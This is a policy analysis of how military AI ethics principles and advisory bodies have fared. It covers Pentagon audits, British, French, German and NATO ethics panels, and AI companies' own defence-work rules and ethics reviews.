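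The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that a directive setting out the office's powers, due by 1 June 2022, was still a draft two years later. The accompanying instruction and the plan for carrying out the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy were also still drafts. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organisations that had merged to form the office, and the drafts would have cancelled or absorbed only six of them. The office and the chief information officer's staff could not agree on the meaning of "digital infrastructure", so each worried that the other was taking over its job.

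The office replied that it had been working from guidance all along and did not need a formal plan to oversee the strategy. It neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, but it sent the Inspector General the finished plan, which resolved that point. The Pentagon had also issued the overdue directive by the time GAO reported in October 2026.

The evaluation is good evidence that responsibility for AI policy was confused in mid-2024. It provides little evidence about the principles themselves, because the evaluators tested no systems and their stated concern was that the Pentagon might miss "the full benefits of AI".

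### The Government Accountability Office's audit in 2026

GAO examined responsible AI directly in an audit that ran from September 2024 to October 2026. It surveyed ten parts of the military, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Cyber Command. Between June and August 2025, each answered questions about one AI use, and GAO updated the summaries to March 2026.

The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A 2023 memo had authorised the posts, including one for an AI ethicist. The office told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganised. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on the AI news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.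 During the gap, four parts of the military ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The council has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

The survey answers, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports them, were mixed.

| Question about one AI use | Result among ten respondents |
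|---|---|
| Have you begun to set up an oversight body? | 9 yes |
| Will you monitor the system's outputs continuously? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole Pentagon, which had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Respondents were also describing their own systems and had a reason to present them favourably, so the four who reported no matching requirements are more informative than the nine who reported oversight bodies. An Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. That makes it hard to meet the "traceable" principle, which calls for auditable data sources and design documents.

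Judging by the dates in these two audits, the weakness in putting the principles into practice began under leaders who supported them. The directive was overdue under Esper's successor, Lloyd Austin, and the council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office in January 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. This pattern fits the decoupling account, in which organisations keep a formal structure but let practice drift. The staffing shortage is harder to date, because the figure comes from a year into Hegseth's tenure. The Pentagon agreed by email with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's need for staff.

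### Cuts to weapons testing

Of the Pentagon's AI principles, "reliable" depends most on other people's work, because someone has to test the systems. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 and its contractor support ended within a week. He projected that this would save $300 million a year.

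*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, a Defense News article on a June 2026 GAO report, describes the later effects. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some left the list because testing had ended or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the drop does not mean that 92 weapons escaped scrutiny. But the remaining staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, often outside their expertise. Hegseth also closed the group responsible for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

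The board's eighth recommendation concerned a different office, which handled testing during development. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case, and its figures cover all weapons, not only those that use AI. Even so, the cuts changed the conditions for reliable military AI more than the principles did. The office lost 96 authorised posts, while the responsible-AI division was never authorised to have more than ten.

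### Whether the principles are still in force

No public order has withdrawn the principles. GAO's October 2026 report treats the 2020 memo, the 2021 memo and the 2022 strategy as guidance that still applies, and the Pentagon agreed to recommendations based on that assumption. In early 2026 the Department of the Air Force still listed the 2021 memo and the 2022 strategy on its website. The revised Directive 3000.09 also refers to the principles.

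Hegseth has nonetheless replaced much of the principles' meaning. His Department of War strategy of 9 January 2026 puts responsible AI under a heading that includes "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The passage bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose usage policies limit lawful military applications, and such limits are also the subject of his order on contract wording. Three days later, he said in a speech at SpaceX, "Gone are the days of equitable AI." He redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the military uses securely and within the law, as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

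Hegseth was rejecting "equitable", one of the five principles, as social ideology. The 2020 text uses the word in a narrower, technical sense, to address unintended bias that can make a military system less accurate in identifying people or objects. Commanders have as much reason as campaigners to remove that kind of error. The new definition's emphasis on truthfulness and security overlaps with "reliable", but it leaves out human judgment, documentation and the ability to switch a system off, and makes existing law the only limit on use.

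Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) observed that the strategy does not explicitly cancel the older preference for human control, which leaves commanders to interpret the two together. Hegseth also ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Its staff told GAO they planned to write new policy or revise existing policy, so the principles could still change. Because the principles rest on memos and a directive rather than a statute, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive them for a particular project.

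Formally, then, the answer in late 2026 is yes, but an official who cited the 2020 principles to slow a project would be relying on a text the defence secretary has partly disowned in public.

### Looking for a system that the principles changed

The only documented change concerns medical software. According to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, a team working with military guidelines for responsible AI realised that its program for reading x-rays could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions, and then tested it on rare types of image. This improvement probably matters to those patients. But the change was to the team's testing, the system had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance, and good engineers might have caught the problem without the guidelines.

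There is no public case of the principles stopping, delaying or altering a weapon, a targeting system or a surveillance tool. Secrecy could hide such cases, because the Pentagon does not publish the results of the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires. It has good reason not to tell an enemy which weapon failed a test and why.

Two facts make it less likely that secrecy hides many refusals. The Pentagon adopted the principles partly to reassure engineers and the public, so officials had reason to publicise a refusal if they could do so safely, perhaps without naming the system. A Marine Corps respondent also told GAO that the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks. If that is true outside the Marine Corps, teams working on the most secret systems could not have used the tools on those networks.

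Six of the ten offices in GAO's survey had identified operational risks in the system they described. Auditors with security clearances could next ask each of the six what it changed as a result, without publishing anything sensitive.

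## Comparison with Britain, France, Germany and NATO

An outside board drafted the Pentagon's AI principles, and officials then edited them. At Britain's Ministry of Defence, officials wrote the principles and asked a panel of outsiders to comment. France has a standing committee that answers the minister's questions. In Germany, a manufacturer helps run an ethics forum inside a fighter programme, and NATO has a board whose members its allies nominate. Any difference in the influence these arrangements give advisers should be visible in what each ministry did next.

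### Who sits on Britain's panel

British officials shared one of the Pentagon's motives. *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel Terms of Reference* (2020) lists retaining "the trust of our industry partners" among the reasons for tackling the ethics of AI. The panel first met in March 2021.

The UK Ministry of Defence's advisory panel had 15 members by June 2022, according to the ministry's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Five worked for the ministry or the armed forces, including the chair, and five were academics. Nick Colosimo was an engineer at BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, and two other members came from smaller technology firms. The other two were Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, and Merel Ekelhof, who worked at the Pentagon's AI centre and attended in a personal capacity. No member came from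 a company that makes large general-purpose AI models.

The ministry appointed the members, who saw draft policies and studies of real projects but had no power to make decisions. In February 2024 the UK government was still considering whether independent experts could look at sensitive uses of AI, according to its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024).

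### What the panel changed

UK Ministry of Defence officials brought five draft principles to the first meeting of the ministry's AI ethics panel, after more than a year of work and talks with over 120 people. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) identifies most speakers by their initials, so outsiders can compare their comments with the text the ministry published 15 months later.

| Comment in March 2021 | Published text, June 2022 |
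|---|---|
| The "Humanity" principle is unclear and overlaps with the laws of war | Renamed "Human-Centricity", about AI's effects on people |
| Responsibility and accountability differ, and the first should underpin the second | "Accountability" renamed "Responsibility", with accountability resting on it |
| Human control should be a separate principle | Control left inside "Responsibility" |
| The focus on people may exclude wider harm, such as environmental damage | Environmental impacts included |
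| The principles should refer to a system's whole life | "Across the entire system lifecycle" |
| The principles should state acceptable thresholds for failure | "Acceptable performance parameters", with no figures |

At the second meeting, on 26 March, officials presented a new draft that the UK Ministry of Defence described as based on the panel's feedback. This is more direct evidence of advisers changing a text than most of the Pentagon's record offers. But the ministry did not adopt the suggestion most relevant to weapons, a separate principle on human control. Colosimo had asked for the thresholds, which would have bound his own company's products as well as the ministry.

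The British text also requires somebody to be accountable for the "outcomes" of an AI system, and systems to be "robust". The Pentagon removed both ideas from its board's draft. The unredacted minutes don't show a panel member asking for either, so both probably came from officials or people they had consulted earlier.

The panel improved the general principles but had no part in the ministry's policy on autonomous weapons or AI safety. Without the panel, officials settled the rule that affects weapons most directly. That rule requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, either through live supervision or by setting the weapon's limits beforehand.

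Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor on the panel, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that members received drafts and gave feedback, in her case often on particular words. She said officials took the feedback very seriously, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. She also wanted another body that had "a stick" and could veto or review operations. The ministry's research laboratory paid for part of her work, she told the committee, so academics without company ties can still depend on the ministry they advise.

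### The Lords' criticism and the reply

The ministry had planned quarterly meetings but held five in the panel's first 25 months. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, obtained the minutes under freedom of information law. Its *Military AI* (2023) found that the ministry still had not finished its guidance on applying the principles. The group also thought that top officials were losing interest, since they had passed the chair to more junior colleagues. That evidence was weaker, and the second most senior civil servant was chairing the panel again by 2024.

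In December 2023 the Lords committee reported that it had not yet seen the transparency and challenge that the government claimed. It asked the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, members, agendas and minutes, and to extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons. Two months later the government accepted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the minutes, which it did by May 2024.

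The Lords' report can't have been the only cause, because the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) show that officials told the panel in September 2023 that they wanted to publish. By then, though, the Lords had already questioned the ministry and members of the panel. Taddeo said the panel raised transparency whenever it met. Its members had been asking for it for more than two years, but the ministry acted only once Parliament was asking too.

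The government conceded less on weapons. It replied that autonomous weapons already fell within the panel's terms, although its 2022 policy showed that officials had not consulted the panel about them. It refused to adopt the committee's definition of an autonomous weapon, arguing that campaigners for a treaty would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the reply only confirmed what the government had already decided to do. They were right about the definition, but publishing the minutes was a real concession.

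### From principles to a British directive

In 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into an internal directive, *JSP 936 Part 1*, and told every defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI ethics. The panel had discussed a draft on applying the principles in April 2023. By its meeting in May 2024, officials had issued the directive internally and did not want comments on the text, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). They did ask for advice, in advance, on urgent wartime purchases that might involve AI. Participants questioned giving up robustness and reliability for speed.

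The panel gained useful knowledge from its company member. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that Colosimo presented "industry perspectives" on AI agents and swarms in February 2025. He warned that unbounded agency would create unbounded risk, and explained how engineers could restrain physical systems, but said cyber systems might be harder to restrain. That last point is more credible because a seller has little reason to volunteer it. But although the ministry had asked members in March 2021 to state any conflicts of interest, it did not start collecting them for publication until May 2024.

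The panel next met in December 2025, ten months after its previous meeting. The ministry had not confirmed a future chair, and members asked to meet more often, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Officials wanted ideas for refreshing the 2022 policy. Members suggested paying more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI and to ways for people to disagree with a machine's output.

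It is unclear whether the UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel still exists. The campaign group Drone Wars UK reported in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that the ministry had replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". But in August 2026 the ministry's web page, *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, still described the panel as active. Drone Wars UK also reported that a new £100 million taskforce for adopting AI quickly had exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls.

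### France's committee and the weapon nobody wanted

Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, set up France's Defence Ethics Committee in January 2020. Its members are soldiers and civilians, and companies have no reserved seats. Its first chair was Bernard Pêcheur, a senior administrative judge. The minister normally chooses the questions it considers. The committee publishes its opinions, but these cover kinds of technology rather than named programmes, so readers can't tell what secret material the members have seen.

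The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) described the military advantages of autonomy, such as speed, precision and protecting soldiers. The committee urged France to give up fully autonomous weapons but would allow weapons with some autonomy if a human could take back control, as SD Québec (2021) reported. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would break the chain of command, offer no assurance of respect for the laws of war and violate military ethics.

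The ministry promised to study the opinion and immediately condemned fully autonomous weapons. In a statement quoted by ActuIA, it defined these as systems that can change their own rules for using lethal force beyond the limits first set. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and a drone that picked and attacked targets under fixed rules would fall outside the definition even if nobody supervised it.

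France had also reached this position before the committee did. Parly publicly refused in 2019 to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. A July 2020 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found that the armed forces saw no operational interest in such weapons. The École de guerre économique's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a business-school report, credits the opinion with having "consolidated" France's position, which seems about right. The committee's second category may have been its larger contribution, because it gave the ministry an ethical argument for weapons the ministry did want. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European countries made a similar division at UN talks, proposing to ban weapons wholly outside human control and regulate the rest.

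A later minister, Sébastien Lecornu, asked the French Defence Ethics Committee for an opinion on AI and defence in general. The committee answered with nine principles and twelve recommendations. Its first principle, that France uses force only in line with international law, restates an existing duty. A public reply to each recommendation, like the one the British government gave the Lords, would make the committee's influence much easier to judge.

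### An ethics forum inside a fighter programme

France, Germany and Spain planned the Future Combat Air System as a fighter jet that would fly with drones and share data with them. Airbus represents Germany in the programme. In 2019 Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute that does much defence work, founded a working group on the responsible use of new technology in the system. In the group, company engineers meet officials, academics and people from think tanks and the churches. The group publishes papers online.

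Airbus, the manufacturer, is a member of the forum and also helped to create it. Unlike in the British and French bodies, the engineers who will design the system hear objections while they can still act on them. However, outsiders depend on those engineers for their knowledge of a largely secret programme. Airbus also has an interest in approval, because the German parliament's budget committee must clear every defence contract above €25 million and some of its members are wary of autonomous weapons.

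The forum's clearest result is research. Airbus staff took a checklist for trustworthy AI, written by the European Commission's expert group, and applied it to possible uses of AI in the aircraft, including target recognition. Fraunhofer FKIE worked on a demonstrator to explore how an operator could check what such software proposes. Neither is a contract requirement. The German government had already ruled out weapons beyond human control in its 2018 coalition agreement, a year before the forum began. Dassault, the French company that leads work on the jet, was not one of the forum's founders. By late 2025, a dispute between Dassault and Airbus over control of the jet had put the programme in doubt.

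### NATO's principles and its review board

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021, covering lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Much of the wording follows the Pentagon's AI principles, including "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but NATO also requires testing for "robustness". Some of the Defense Innovation Board's phrases reached the whole alliance through the Pentagon. Britain's government says its defence ministry also played a leading role in developing the NATO principles.

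The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board came a year after the principles, so it could affect only how NATO applies them. Member states nominate its members, so a company has no seat in its own right. The board does not publish minutes. Its first task was a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO wanted by the end of 2023, but in February 2024 the UK government said the board was still developing it.

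In March 2025, six months after stating the requirement, NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI tool for commanders that grew out of Project Maven. If the board reviewed the purchase, NATO has not published the result.

### The five tests applied

| Test | Britain's panel | France's committee | Fighter forum | NATO's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice came first? | For the principles' wording, not for weapons policy | Not for the ban; perhaps for the conditions | Yes, before the design was fixed | No, the principles came first |
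| Rule changed? | Yes | Probably its categories | No known rule | Standard unfinished in early 2024 |
| Staff and money? | Senior officers named; panel's part unclear | Unclear | Research only | Unclear |
| System stopped or altered? | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Outlasted its leaders? | Principles yes, panel in doubt | Yes | Depends on the aircraft | Principles yes |

Four bodies are too few to show which arrangement works best. They differ in law, membership, secrecy and purpose, so nobody can say which difference produced a given result. They also borrowed from one another. Ekelhof advised Britain while working for the Pentagon, and Britain and the United States both shaped NATO's text, so similar principles in three places should not be counted as three separate successes for advisers.

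The comparison suggests that keeping companies off a board is unlikely to be enough to give it power over weapons. The French committee has no seats reserved for companies, yet it has no visible control over weapons programmes. The British panel improved a text even though BAE had a seat. All four bodies can only advise, and none has publicly stopped a system.

Changes within one country are more informative than differences between countries, because fewer other things vary. The British panel had much the same members before and after the Lords' inquiry, but the ministry published the panel's minutes only afterwards. This suggests that outside scrutiny matters more than the choice of advisers, at least for openness. Britain's refresh of its 2022 policy offers another chance to check the panel's influence, since officials asked it for ideas before finishing the new text. If the ministry publishes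 both the panel's comments and the new policy, outsiders can again compare them.

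## Case histories of companies' own ethics boards and principles

An AI company can influence military AI without advising anyone in government, by deciding which military work it will do. Some companies have written principles or set up an ethics board to guide that decision. Such principles bind only the company, which can usually drop them when it likes. Because a ministry can often replace a supplier that refuses, a company can follow its principles and still have no effect on the military.

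### What makes an ethics board effective

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates such a board. The paper is a conceptual guide based on existing boards and corporate governance research. It can help explain why a board fails, but it doesn't measure how often boards succeed. Four of the choices matter most for military work: who appoints the members, whether the board's decisions bind the company, what information members can see and whether they publish their findings.

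A company that appoints every member of its ethics board can change the board's direction over time. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often pick the first members, who should then choose their own successors. They also argue that a company should not be able to remove members for decisions it dislikes.

A board's decisions bind a company only if the company agrees to that by contract, which normally means setting the board up as a separate legal body. Even then, a company that ignores a ruling faces only a claim for breach of contract. Managers can disband an internal board at any time. In 2023 only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and those concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram.

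Internal boards can find out what a company is doing more easily than outsiders, who depend on what the company shares. The company can withhold facts or bury them in long documents. Military work makes this worse, because a board member without a security clearance cannot read about a classified project.

A purely advisory board can gain some power by publishing its findings, as the FDA's drug committees did through public votes. Members can also resign in protest. In June 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the 11 members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days. The members probably had more effect by leaving than they would have by staying, but Axon replaced the board with a council that comments on a limited number of products. The case also differs from military AI because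 Axon sells to police forces and wanted to put the drones in schools, where public opinion counts for more than it does in a secret military programme.

### Google's pledge and its one-week council

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees objected to its work on Project Maven. It pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that broke international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. Google had already decided not to continue with Maven when it issued the principles, so they did not cause that decision.

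The pledge had its clearest effect that October, when Google declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Outsiders cannot tell whether the concern about principles would have been enough on its own. The Pentagon chose Microsoft, then cancelled the contract after a legal dispute and bought cloud services through a replacement worth up to $9 billion. Google won a share of the replacement in December 2022, while its pledge was still in force.

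In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which its legal chief, Kent Walker, said would "question our assumptions" (ITPro, *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*). The council's eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, Kay Coles James, and Dyan Gibbons, who ran a drone company. They were to meet four times that year and publish a summary.

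Google closed the council about a week later, before its first meeting. Employees had petitioned against two of the appointments, objecting particularly to James because of her views on transgender people, and one member, Alessandro Acquisti, had publicly resigned. Schuett and colleagues draw the lesson that companies should choose a board's first members carefully. But better-chosen members might not have had much power over military work, because Google picked the members, decided what they would see and did not have to follow their advice. Four meetings a year would also have left little time to examine individual contracts.

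Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google had given no outsider the right to enforce it, so the company could drop it without anyone else's consent.

### The drone contest Google left

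Google's internal review continued after its pledge ended. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into actions by groups of unmanned vehicles, as described in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Google's entry was among the successful ones, but on 11 February the company told the government that it was pulling out.

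Google's official reason for leaving a Pentagon drone swarm contest was a lack of "resourcing", but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The Next Web concluded that the review could not approve the project, but the records as Bloomberg described them show only the order of events. The review probably did matter, since Google had thought the project worth entering a few weeks earlier and some of the staff who worked on it were disappointed to leave. Google also had a reason to give the Pentagon a blander explanation, because Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

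The contest continued without Google. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's repost of the full Bloomberg story, lists OpenAI, Palantir and xAI among the companies the Pentagon picked to compete. The contest was to run for six months, with later stages covering "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". No press report from its first months suggests that Google's exit delayed the contest, changed its rules or weakened the field. The Pentagon had several other suppliers, so losing one did it very little harm.

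Anthropic also entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest while negotiating with the Pentagon over the company's own limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that its proposal did not cross its line on fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon did not select it. OpenAI took part through other companies' bids and limited its role to translating voice commands into digital instructions. Its technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026).

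OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly objected to fully autonomous weapons, and Google still said such weapons needed "appropriate human oversight". Yet Google withdrew, OpenAI accepted a narrow role and Anthropic applied. The companies' stated positions were therefore a poor guide to what they would do. Their general principles didn't establish whether turning a spoken order into instructions for a swarm counted as helping to build an autonomous weapon, so each company had to judge that for itself.

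OpenAI's limit may not have required the Pentagon to give anything up. The Decoder reported that several defence officials were worried about putting generative AI into weapons and wanted it only to translate commands. If those officials had got their way, the military would have set the same limit without OpenAI. The company also could not prevent another supplier from building the parts it declined to build, and the voice controls would be useful to the finished swarm whoever supplied the rest.

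### OpenAI's move from a ban to a review

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words, saying it wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity projects with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It kept its bans on developing weapons and on harming people. The old ban probably did limit what OpenAI sold to armed forces, but the Pentagon had other AI suppliers at the time and is not known to have cancelled any military project because of the ban.

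By the end of February 2026, OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It announced three red lines, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned soon afterwards. She wrote that the company had not defined its guardrails well enough before announcing the deal, according to Michigan Public (2026).

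OpenAI published a fuller set of principles on 8 July, more than four months after the agreement. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), David Kris, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, helped run the process and gave his own judgement, and the company held listening sessions with staff. This was wider consultation than most companies have described. It came too late to shape the agreement, but it might influence later contracts.

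OpenAI regards the red lines and the July principles as consistent, but the principles are more permissive on weapons. The red line on weapons, read on its own, bars OpenAI's technology from directing any autonomous weapon. The principles rule out systems that attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". They don't require a person to approve every action, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use. That wording could allow a weapon that picks its own targets within limits set by a commander.

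The principles do not ban targeting work either, although systems that automate much of it must face "heightened scrutiny". A person in the loop is not enough, because reviewers are also supposed to ask whether that person has the time and understanding to overrule the system. That question is useful when software proposes targets quickly. But the main standard closely resembles the one the Pentagon already applies under Directive 3000.09. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reported that in April Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, had described the company's approach in the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate human judgment". Because the two standards are so similar, OpenAI's principles will seldom require it to refuse Pentagon work.

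OpenAI promises a "set process" for reviewing proposed uses, with past decisions building up into something like case law. But it calls the results "recommendations" and does not specify who makes them, who can overrule them or whether a refusal is final. Courts publish their rulings so that later parties can rely on them and critics can point out inconsistencies. OpenAI will share its precedents within the company, as far as legal and security duties allow, but has not promised to publish them. Unless it does, outsiders will not know whether it has ever used the process to turn a project down.

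### The people OpenAI hired

Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategic initiatives at OpenAI, worked in defence policy for more than 15 years and was deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary. Despite its headline, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions no team that enforces those limits and no power to stop a project. Her title suggests a strategy job, although she may well have a say in how OpenAI applies its principles. Someone who knows how the Pentagon makes decisions could spot a risky request that an engineer would miss, and could also help the company win more work.

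OpenAI has also hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, as a senior counsellor. OpenAI says part of his job is to help its teams understand the operational needs of national security institutions. The role therefore brings the military's views into the company, whereas an advisory seat would take the company's views to the military. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an academic who thought the appointment could raise concerns about conflicts of interest.

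The best evidence of a change comes from Sarah Yager, who became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June 2026 and focuses on military uses. Yager told a conference in October that she had hesitated to take the job because she suspected it was a branding exercise. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) reports that she has since brought in international experts to test the models with prompts about "really high stakes engagements". Engineers adjusted the models in response, including on the laws of war.

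This changed the product, which is more than most ethics boards can show. A model that knows the Geneva Conventions better might give a military lawyer or planner a better answer. But Yager is describing her own work, and she gave no example of an operation that went differently. Her work also doesn't decide which uses the company accepts. She said that what armed forces might do with AI in targeting "keeps me up at night", so she may not think the company's safeguards have settled the matter.

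### Anthropic's advisory council

Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. Its members included the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, the former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan, and the former CIA deputy director David Cohen. The company wanted them to help it find government uses for AI, in fields such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, and set standards for responsible use. Anthropic appointed the members and does not have to follow their advice.

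Six months later Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Amodei argued for the company's two limits under his own name. There is no public record of whether the council supported the refusal, opposed it or gave any advice, and the same is true of the drone contest. Members with careers in defence and intelligence would have been well placed to predict how the Pentagon would react. Anthropic may have gone ahead despite their warning, or it may not have asked them, in which case the council had no part in the company's most important military decision so far.

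Anthropic's limits clearly constrained the company, whose managers gave up its Pentagon contract rather than drop them. On the evidence so far, the council, by contrast, looks more like a way to gain access to government than a check on Anthropic's military work.

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft reviews proposed uses of AI as part of its ordinary business. Staff must report a proposed use if it could affect someone's legal position or life chances, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The company's Office of Responsible AI then reviews the case and can set conditions or advise against the deal. A separate committee, AETHER, has about 20 members, advises senior leaders, and regularly invites engineers to its working groups, according to Schuett and colleagues.

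Internal reviewers have advantages over an outside council. They see a project before the sale, can question engineers, and handle many cases instead of holding a few discussions a year. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply facial recognition for a California police force's cars and body cameras because the software was more likely to misidentify women and people from minorities. Microsoft has not published a similar account of the military projects its reviewers have rejected or altered, so their effect on military use is unknown.

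In September 2025 Microsoft restricted a military customer by enforcing its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Earlier that year the company had said it found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, while admitting that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

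Journalists, employees and outside lawyers did more than the routine review to bring this about. This is the clearest case here of a company's rule affecting a military customer, because the unit lost a service it was using. But the unit reportedly moved the data elsewhere and may have continued the surveillance with another supplier.

### Are these boards ethics washing?

Schuett and colleagues describe ethics washing as using principles mainly for public relations. The case for applying the term to military AI is that the company writes the rule, chooses who interprets it, and can amend it when the business changes, as Google and OpenAI both did.

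| Rule or body | Did it constrain the company? | How long did it last? | Did military use change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge | Partly; one of two reasons for not bidding in 2018 | June 2018 to February 2025 | None known |
| Google's external council | No | About a week | No |
| Google's internal review | Probably, in the drone contest | Still in use in February 2026 | None known; the contest continued |
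| OpenAI's ban on military use | Probably | Until January 2024 | None known |
| OpenAI's July 2026 principles | No refusal made public | In force in November 2026 | Models adjusted; effect on operations unknown |
| Anthropic's council | No known role | Set up in August 2025 | None known |
| Microsoft's sensitive-use review | Yes, for a police sale | Since 2019 | None known through the review |

Critics can also point out that less than three months after leaving the drone contest, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A military team could therefore use Gemini for work that Google would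 not do itself. The Next Web argued that the difference between selling general access and building a weapon may mean little on a network Google cannot monitor.

The defence of these rules is that turning down even one contract has an effect. Google's engineers did not build the swarm software, the company gave up a chance at the prize money, and the Pentagon had one fewer bidder to choose from. Google also kept its reasons private, citing resources and saying nothing until Bloomberg found the records. That is hard to explain as public relations, because a company that wanted only to look ethical would have announced the withdrawal.

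Because the refusal was private, other bidders could not cite it, Google's staff could not hold the company to it, and the Pentagon received no argument that it might have had to answer. The prize was small for a company of Google's size, so refusing it shows less commitment than turning down a large contract would have. The refusal is good evidence that the ethics review was more than a display, but it does little to show that the review influenced the military.

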